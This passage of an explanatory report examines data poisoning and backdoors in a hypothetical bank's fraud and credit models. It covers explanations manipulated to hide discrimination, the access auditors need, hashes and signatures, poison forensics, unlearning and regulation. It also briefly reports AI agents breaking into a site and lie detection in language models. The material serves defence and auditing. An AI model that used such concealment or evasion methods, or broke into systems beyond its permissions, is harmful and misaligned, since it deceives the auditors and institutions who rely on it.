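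The attack has limits. The version for LIME made the same decisions as $f$ for every test applicant, but the version for SHAP agreed with $f$ only 80% of the time, so hiding the discrimination from SHAP also reduced it. Models built to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP. TreeSHAP calculates its values from the trees, so the results don't carry over directly to the invented bank's scoring model. The attacker also has to write the deployed model, which a customer who only adds false records can't do. If a customer had planted a backdoor with false records, an accurate explanation of a triggered payment might well show that the trigger had lowered the score.

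Later studies describe other ways to manipulate explanations. According to *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), someone who prepares the data can make a feature look less important by changing how it is encoded, for example by grouping exact values into ranges. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022) showed that a backdoor can change the explanation as well as the decision. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) reports experiments in which users needed impractically many queries to detect manipulated explanations. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) concludes that a company can hide unfair decisions even if its predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on explanations and doesn't inspect the model.

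Researchers have also proposed defences. *SHLIME* (2025) repeats the experiments by Slack and colleagues and combines LIME and SHAP to make them harder to fool. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) avoids altered records by fitting one simple model to the decisions a system has already made and measuring how much each feature helps to predict them. This method needs no extra queries, compared with 500 per decision for SHAP and 5,000 for LIME by default, so the system has no unusual inputs to detect. Rawal and colleagues call the method invulnerable to attacks of this kind. But it learns from ordinary decisions, so it would reveal little about a trigger that rarely appears in them.

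### How much access auditors need

The access a model's owner grants also limits what an auditor can check. The table applies four levels of access defined by Casper and colleagues to the invented bank's document reader.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What he could do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to his own queries | Compare error rates between groups of customers |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as word probabilities | Look for answers that are unusually certain |
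| White-box | Weights, activations and the ability to fine-tune | Scan for triggers or compare the reader with an earlier version |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | Look for poisoned examples and find out who supplied them |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. They cite evidence that black-box tests are unreliable for finding backdoors and other failures that don't show up in ordinary test sets. An auditor who can only submit queries also can't test a model separately from the filters around it, and a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

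To address concerns about trade secrets, the developer can run the auditor's programs on its own servers without releasing the weights, invite auditors to a secure room on its premises, or bind them by contracts like those used for financial auditors.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access, the ability to query a model, is the minimum for an informative audit, works for any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. Query results also show how the system would behave in practice, which documents about its development may not. Both papers accept that some audits need more than queries, and they differ mainly in emphasis. Neither measured how much each level of access helps.

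Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used neural networks as simulated auditors to measure how access, data and compute affect an audit, in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* In one task, the auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups. More queries and a larger auditing network helped much more than access to the model's internals, because the difference in treatment is visible in the outputs.

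In another task, the auditor had to detect a developer who cheated by answering a query with the model's response to a different input. The measure was the probability that the auditor ranked a manipulated answer above an honest one, so 0.5 means guessing. With access only to the predictions, the auditor stayed at about 0.5 however many queries it made. Access to the raw score and all the hidden layers raised that probability by about 0.19 on average.

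Goyal and colleagues also tested lie detection on four large language models. Without access to hidden layers, the auditor had an average score of 0.90 after training on 3,000 examples. With access to one hidden layer, it reached 0.92 after 100 examples and 0.98 after 3,000. But when the best-equipped auditors were tested on kinds of lies they hadn't seen in training, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

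None of these tasks involved a backdoor. The results suggest that an auditor can use queries to check whether the invented bank treats two groups of applicants differently, but may need access to the model's internals to detect deliberate concealment. The results on new kinds of lies also give auditors a reason not to trust a detector that its developers tested only on backdoors they had planted themselves.

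Auditors often have less access than Casper and colleagues want. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access to the most advanced models is often limited to queries and still depends on the developer's discretion. Goyal and colleagues describe the external investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Three researchers had six days and seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved. A company's own staff may be able to see everything, but *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outsiders can observe behaviour in real use that internal tests don't reveal.

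A vendor that won't release its model could run an agreed set of tests itself and publish signed results. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026) proposes this for models of electricity grids, after finding defects in two of them. Investigating those defects was possible only because the developers had released the models' weights and preprocessing details. A signature shows who issued the results and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the vendor ran the tests honestly, which is the problem in Goyal and colleagues' second task.

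Full access has limits too, as the scanner results in the previous section showed. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe poison for language models that survived 11 defences applied to the training data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. They say defenders can't filter it out even if they know exactly how the attacker made it, and recommend inspecting the trained model as well as the data.

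### The model that made the decision may be gone

Suppose the police ask the invented bank in November about a payment from February. The bank has retrained its model three times since the payment. The current model might score it 0.08 or 0.30, but the bank couldn't tell from either score why the payment passed in February.

To repeat the decision, the bank needs the old weights. The study of electricity-grid models also required the exact preprocessing steps, the statistics used to scale the inputs and the order of the columns. A bank would also need the customer's features as they stood that day, because a total calculated later would include payments he made after the decision. If the bank used an outside language model, the vendor may have since replaced that version without keeping a copy for its customers.

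### An error doesn't prove an attack

If the bank finds the wrong labels, it still has to work out how they got there. Suppose one analyst handled 60 suspicious freight alerts and closed 31 as harmless, while her colleagues wrongly close about 10% of such alerts. At their rate she would have closed about six, so chance is a very poor explanation. But she might have misread the policy, followed a manager's bad advice or taken a bribe, and the labels would look the same in all three cases.

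Mondaq's *Poisoned At The Source* says that the investigation, legal analysis and repair all depend on whether someone acted deliberately. Evidence of intent would probably have to come from outside the model, for example from payments to the analyst, messages between her and the customer, or a log showing that she reopened old cases to change them.

### What ordinary audits do catch

Conventional audits are good at finding broad damage. In the insurance experiment by Kure and colleagues, label flipping cut the F1 score from 0.83 to 0.42 for fraud and from 0.98 to 0.85 for honest claims. Testing the model on correctly labeled data would reveal drops of that size immediately.

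They can also find an affected group, such as the freight firms, if someone thinks to test it. Even without labels, analysts who reviewed a random ten of the 40 freight payments in the validation set would find at least one suspicious payment about 98% of the time. Auditors often compare results by gender or race, so poisoning aimed at one of those groups is more likely to be found than poisoning that favours freight firms in one region.

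Changed files are easier to detect than changed behaviour. If an engineer swaps the model's weights between validation and deployment, the deployed file's hash no longer matches the approved one. An auditor can check this without understanding the weights, as long as they have a copy of the approved hash that the engineer couldn't alter.

An auditor can also ask where each part of the training data came from. If nobody can trace the source of a batch of 201 records, the bank has a reason to investigate even if every record looks plausible. This check would work against an engineer who inserted rows into a table, but not against a customer who made 201 real payments, because the bank would have complete documents for them.

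### Demonstrations, forecasts and real cases

There seems to be no publicly documented case of anyone deliberately poisoning a bank's or insurer's compliance model. The press has published warnings and forecasts, but incident databases may contain cases it hasn't covered.

Russian security companies expect AI systems to play a part in roughly 5% to 10% of attacks on banks in 2026, according to Kommersant's *Интеллекту тесно в банках* (2026). One of them expects prompt injection and data poisoning to be the main methods. These companies sell protection against such attacks, and they give no example of a poisoned bank model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic: Even a Little Data Poisoning Can Corrupt AI Models* says that investment firms using AI for trading or compliance see poisoning as a top risk, but it doesn't report an incident either.

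The financial experiments described in earlier sections were demonstrations in which researchers poisoned data they controlled, trained their own models and knew what to look for. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026) models a hypothetical scenario in which a compromised AI vendor could affect many banks at once. It makes the plausible point that a gradual decline in the quality of laundering alerts would let laundering go undetected for longer, with related fraud losses building up slowly rather than appearing immediately.

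The lack of known cases may mean that such attacks are rare, since a launderer has simpler options, such as splitting payments or bribing an analyst to close a single alert. It may also mean that banks don't recognize the attacks. A bank with a poisoned model might see only a few suspicious payments that the model missed, and could easily blame a weak model or a careless analyst.

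## Proving where data and models came from, and recovering from an attack

If the hypothetical bank discovers that its model has been letting money-laundering payments through, it needs records of the training data, the training process and which model it used. Checking these records regularly can also expose some tampering before it does harm. But a record can be genuine and still describe poisoned data.

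### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a fingerprint of a file, typically 256 bits long whatever the file's size. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash, so matching hashes prove that two copies are identical. They don't show who made the file or whether its contents are true.

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency), the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends keeping data changes in an append-only ledger. People can add entries to such a ledger but can't remove or rewrite old ones unnoticed. One way to build it is to include the previous hash in each new one:

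$$h_t=H(h_{t-1}\,\Vert\,d_t).$$

Here $d_t$ is the latest change to the data, $H$ is the hash function, and $\Vert$ joins two pieces of text. Anyone who rewrites an old entry has to recalculate every later hash, so an auditor who kept a copy of the latest hash would notice the change.

A digital signature also ties a file to a signer, who uses a secret key to produce a code for the file. Anyone can check the code with the matching public key, and a valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed this exact file. This would have helped against PoisonGPT, the tampered model uploaded under a misspelling of EleutherAI's name. A hash published on the same page would have matched the tampered file, but the uploaders couldn't have produced EleutherAI's signature.

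A signature on an already poisoned file proves only that the file has not changed since signing. Suppose a database engineer inserts the 201 false freight records on Monday, and the data manager signs the table on Tuesday. The signature will still be valid years later. If the engineer instead inserts them on Wednesday, the signature check fails, and NSA advises aborting the training run and auditing the whole database.

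NSA also recommends that whoever revises the data sign the revision. A dishonest analyst's labels would pass this check, because she has the authority to make them. Her signature would still help an investigator, since she couldn't easily claim that a colleague closed the alerts.

### Inventories, training logs and proofs of training

An inventory of components, sometimes called a bill of materials, lists the datasets, base models, adapters and software in a system, with their versions and suppliers. If a supplier announces that one version of an adapter contained a backdoor, the bank can look up every system that uses that version. But the inventory contains only what staff and suppliers reported, and a component can be listed without being tested.

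A training log records the hash of the training data, the code version, the settings, the random seed and who started the run. It is useful mainly because it lets somebody else repeat the training. If the second run produces the same model file, the log is very probably accurate. With large neural networks, the second file may differ slightly even when the log is accurate, because parallel processors can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. An engineer who controls the log can record a clean dataset and train on another, and nobody will discover this without repeating the run.

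A cryptographic proof of training addresses this problem for outsiders who may not see the data. The vendor publishes hashes of the dataset $D$ and the weights $\theta$, then computes a proof that

$$\theta=\text{Train}(D,c,r),$$

where $c$ is the training code with its settings and $r$ stands for the random choices. A customer can check the proof without repeating the training. If it is valid, the vendor didn't edit the weights afterwards or secretly add records to $D$. If $r$ also comes from a source the vendor can't influence, he can't tamper with the random choices, as in the undetectable backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues. But the equation holds equally well if $D$ contains 250 poisoned documents. Computing the proof also takes far more work than the training itself, which makes the method hard to apply to large language models.

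| Record | Attack it can reveal | Attack that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | An engineer swaps the weights after validation | Poison that was already in the file |
| Signature | A stranger offers an altered copy as the developer's own | Poison that the signer didn't notice or added himself |
| Component inventory | The bank uses a component that others have found to be corrupt | An undiscovered backdoor in a listed component |
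| Training log | Someone trained the model differently from the record, if a second person repeats the run | Accurately recorded training on poisoned data |
| Proof of training | The vendor edited the weights or used undeclared data | Poison in the declared data |

### Preserving the evidence and tracing the records

Suppose the police ask the invented bank in early October about a freight payment from February. The bank finds that the payment scored 0.1496 and raised no alert, but it has since retrained the model.

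The bank first has to preserve the evidence. It copies February's model and the current one, along with their preprocessing code, thresholds, training data and logs. It hashes everything and stores the copies where its engineers can't change them. It also postpones the next retraining, which would add more wrong labels. Monitoring has to continue in the meantime, so the bank writes a rule that sends every freight payment from the region to an analyst, whatever its score.

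Next, the bank compares the training data for February's model with an older snapshot. If an engineer inserted the 201 records, they have no counterpart in the payment system, and the ledger shows which user account added them, though someone else may have used that account. If a customer made 201 real payments, the bank has to look into who that customer is and why they made them.

### Poison forensics

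An investigator can also start from a wrong decision and work back to the records that caused it. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for doing this with neural networks. The method requires the model, all of its training data and the exact input it misclassified.

1. For each training record, the software estimates how forgetting it would change the weights in the network's last layer. It then divides the records into two clusters with similar effects.
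2. It fine-tunes the network to forget one cluster and keep the rest.
3. If the network is still at least as confident in the wrong answer, the software clears that cluster.
4. It divides the remaining records again and stops when it can't clear any more.

If $F$ is the original network, $F^-$ the network after forgetting, $x_a$ the misclassified input and $y_a$ the wrong answer, the condition for clearing a cluster is

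$$\ell(F^-(x_a),y_a)\le \ell(F(x_a),y_a).$$

In a test with a small yellow square as the trigger, the average loss $\ell$ was initially 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of about 91% for the wrong answer. The loss fell to 0.02 (about 98%) after the network forgot an innocent cluster and rose to 6.91 (about 0.1%) after it forgot a poisoned one, so the two kinds of cluster were easy to distinguish.

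Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, at least 98.4% of the records the method flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned records. For the malware attack by Severi and colleagues, on a table with 2,351 features per file, the figures were 99.2% and 98.2%, compared with 2.1% and 15.1% for an adapted version of spectral signatures. Average search times ranged from two minutes to three and a half hours.

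Attackers who knew the method could weaken it only by weakening their own attack. In a face-recognition test, 10,000 decoy images lowered the share of correct accusations from 99.8% to 94.1%, but they also cut the attack success rate from 99.8% to 21.0%. (The paper's summary puts the largest loss below 4%, which doesn't fit this result.)

At 94.1%, about one flagged record in 17 is innocent, which matters if the bank wants to dismiss somebody. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could design a misclassified input to make the method implicate an innocent supplier. They want a person to confirm the result, and say that nobody can assign blame without reliable provenance, a verifiable record of where each piece of data came from. In their tests, the method never classified ordinary mistakes or evasion attacks as poisoning.

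The freight attack would be harder to trace. Removing the influence of the 201 false records from the model would raise the score from 0.1496 to 0.30, but removing that of the group's 140 genuine harmless records would also raise it, to 60/261, or about 0.23. By this test, both sets help to hide the laundering payment. The result would depend on whether the clustering could separate them, which it probably couldn't if the false records closely match the genuine ones. A tree-based scoring model also lacks the gradients that the method uses to form its clusters.

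Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, extend the search to the participants who poisoned a joint model. A group of banks that used secure aggregation would probably lack the individual updates needed for this. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) describes HARVEY, which trains a reference model to learn the backdoor much better than the ordinary data. It then uses this model to split the training set into poisoned and clean parts, and repeats the process to improve the split.

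### Retraining, comparing decisions and reopening cases

Suppose the bank concludes that its snapshot from the previous December is clean. A model trained on that snapshot once again gives the freight group a score of 0.30. The bank runs every payment since January through this model and the versions it actually used, then lists the payments where their alert decisions differ.

Some disagreements will have nothing to do with the attack, because the newer models also learned from newer records, and two models trained on the same data can differ by chance. Suppose the list contains 300 freight payments and 2,000 others spread thinly over many groups. The December model disagrees on every freight payment in the region since January, which is a much clearer sign of a problem than a few disagreements in each other group.

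Analysts who didn't handle the original cases then review the 300 payments. At the rate assumed earlier, they find 90 that involve laundering. The bank reports these late and checks which other decisions the missed alerts affected, such as loans to the recipients. If someone had poisoned the credit model against one district, the bank would instead have to find the applicants it wrongly refused and offer them a new decision.

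Only then can the bank safely train a replacement that includes this year's records. Deleting the 201 false records and correcting the 90 labels returns the group's score to 150/500, or 0.30. As shown earlier, deleting the false records alone would no longer be enough.

The bank may also fail to find all the poison. With 201 false records and no newer ones, finding and removing just one would be enough, because the score would rise to exactly 0.15. A more cautious attacker might have added 1,100. If the bank found 80% of them, the remaining 220 would keep the score at 60/420, or about 0.143. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) found a similar problem in experiments that manipulated 1% of a training set. Retraining without 80% of the manipulated examples did not remove the harm.

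Recovery is even harder when a dishonest analyst has worked at the bank for years, because the bank may have no clean snapshot. But if an engineer only swapped the deployed weights, the bank can restore the approved file and go straight to reviewing the decisions.

### Can a model unlearn poison?

The invented bank retrains its scoring model every quarter anyway, but retraining a large language model is expensive. Machine unlearning is meant to alter a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples.

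Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, giving each a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing power used for the original training. No method removed the effects of every attack. In one test, 750 poisoned images had reduced a classifier's accuracy to 81.7%.

| Repair | Accuracy afterwards |
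|---|---:|
| Retraining from scratch without the poison | 89.2% |
| Continuing to train on the clean images | 87.7% |
| SCRUB, an unlearning method that uses a teacher and a student model | 85.5% |
| Retraining only the last layers | 49.9% |
| Reversing the training steps on the poisoned images | 10.0% (guessing) |

Continued training on clean images came close to full retraining here. It usually failed against targeted attacks, although ordinary accuracy stayed competitive. A bank that checked only the repaired model's accuracy would therefore think it had removed the poison.

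Another common check is to test whether the model still seems to remember the deleted examples. By that test, most of the methods appeared to work. Pawelczyk and colleagues then used a more sensitive one. They added random noise $\xi_z$ of size $\epsilon$ to some training examples and later calculated

$$I_z=\frac{g_z\cdot\xi_z}{\epsilon\lVert g_z\rVert},$$

where $g_z$ shows how the model's loss changes with small changes to the original, noise-free example. If the model has truly forgotten the noisy examples, $I_z$ averages about zero. This test still found traces of the noise after unlearning.

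They suggest two reasons for the failures. Poisoned examples move the weights further than the same number of ordinary ones, and they move them in directions that training on clean data doesn't correct. Logistic regression shows the second effect clearly. The pull of one record on the weight $w_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}=(p-y)\,x_j,$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability, $y$ the label and $x_j$ the value of the feature. In the earlier example, an attacker gave payments through a certain agent a weight of −4. If no clean record uses that agent, $x_j$ is 0 in all of them, and the weight stays at −4 however long the training continues, unless the procedure also shrinks all weights.

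*MUBox* (2025) also assumes that the owner knows which data is poisoned, and it too finds that the success of unlearning varies significantly with the attack and its setting. One method maintained accuracy with 2,500 flipped labels but not with 5,000. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing unlearning methods get rapidly worse when the owner has identified less than 80% of the manipulated data.

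One encouraging exception is Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which weakens the weights that matter much more for the examples to be forgotten than for the rest. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, SSD removed a simple backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10% of the manipulated data. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) built on SSD and tested cases where the defender had found as few as one poisoned example. But SSD was also among the eight methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested, so its success depends on the attack.

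*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) proposes fine-tuning the model on more examples with the trigger, which isolates the change in the weights that belongs to the backdoor. It also covers defenders who don't know the trigger and have only a few clean examples. The invented bank could discard its own fine-tuning of the document reader and start again from the vendor's model. It would need unlearning, or a new model, only if the vendor's version was corrupt.

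### What the rules require

The three official texts most relevant to these questions are the EU's AI Act, the data security guidance from NSA and its partners, and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the SR 11-7 letter.

| Text | Who has to follow it | Evidence | Would it expose a backdoor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems, once the duties apply | Documents on the data, the tests and the security measures | Only if the provider chooses a suitable test |
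| US model risk guidance | Nobody; mainly meant for banks with over $30 billion in assets | Validation, monitoring and documentation | Unlikely |
| AI data security guidance | Nobody | Hashes, signatures, a ledger and suppliers' certificates | It could expose later tampering, but not poison that arrived with the data |

Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and the manipulation of pre-trained components. A provider is anyone who develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into use under their own name, so a bank that builds and uses its own model counts as one.

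The Act lists models that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, along with those used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The credit entry exempts systems for detecting financial fraud, and the list doesn't include money-laundering monitoring by banks. If the invented bank operated in the EU, Article 15 would therefore apply to its credit model but probably not to its transaction monitoring. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties for listed uses such as credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028. Providers of credit and insurance models assess their own compliance, and the Act doesn't prescribe a test for backdoors.

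US supervisors can't criticize a bank merely for departing from the model risk guidance, but they can still act if poor management of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) adds that the agencies withdrew the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

Sound practice in the new text includes having independent experts challenge a model's design, comparing its output with real outcomes, and validating vendors' products even if the vendor withholds its code or data. As described earlier, comparing output with outcomes works much better for approved loans than for money laundering. The sections on development and validation don't mention poisoning or tampering. In urgent cases, the Federal Reserve also allows a bank to use a model before validating it, with closer monitoring or limits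 on its use.

The data security guidance is voluntary too. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. Following the guidance would create much of the evidence that the invented bank needed in October. The guidance also recommends requiring suppliers to certify that their data and models are free of known compromised data, but a supplier could honestly certify data or a model containing poison that nobody has found.

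Two other pieces of its advice could mislead a bank. NSA suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poison. That can work for the freight group if the new records are correctly labeled freight payments, but in experiments by Souly and colleagues, more than 20 times as much clean text did not stop a model from learning a backdoor. NSA also treats abrupt changes in performance as probable attacks and slow ones as probable drift, meaning that the world has changed since training. A bank following that rule would probably blame drift if a customer lowered the freight group's score gradually, as in the earlier example of 60 harmless payments each quarter.
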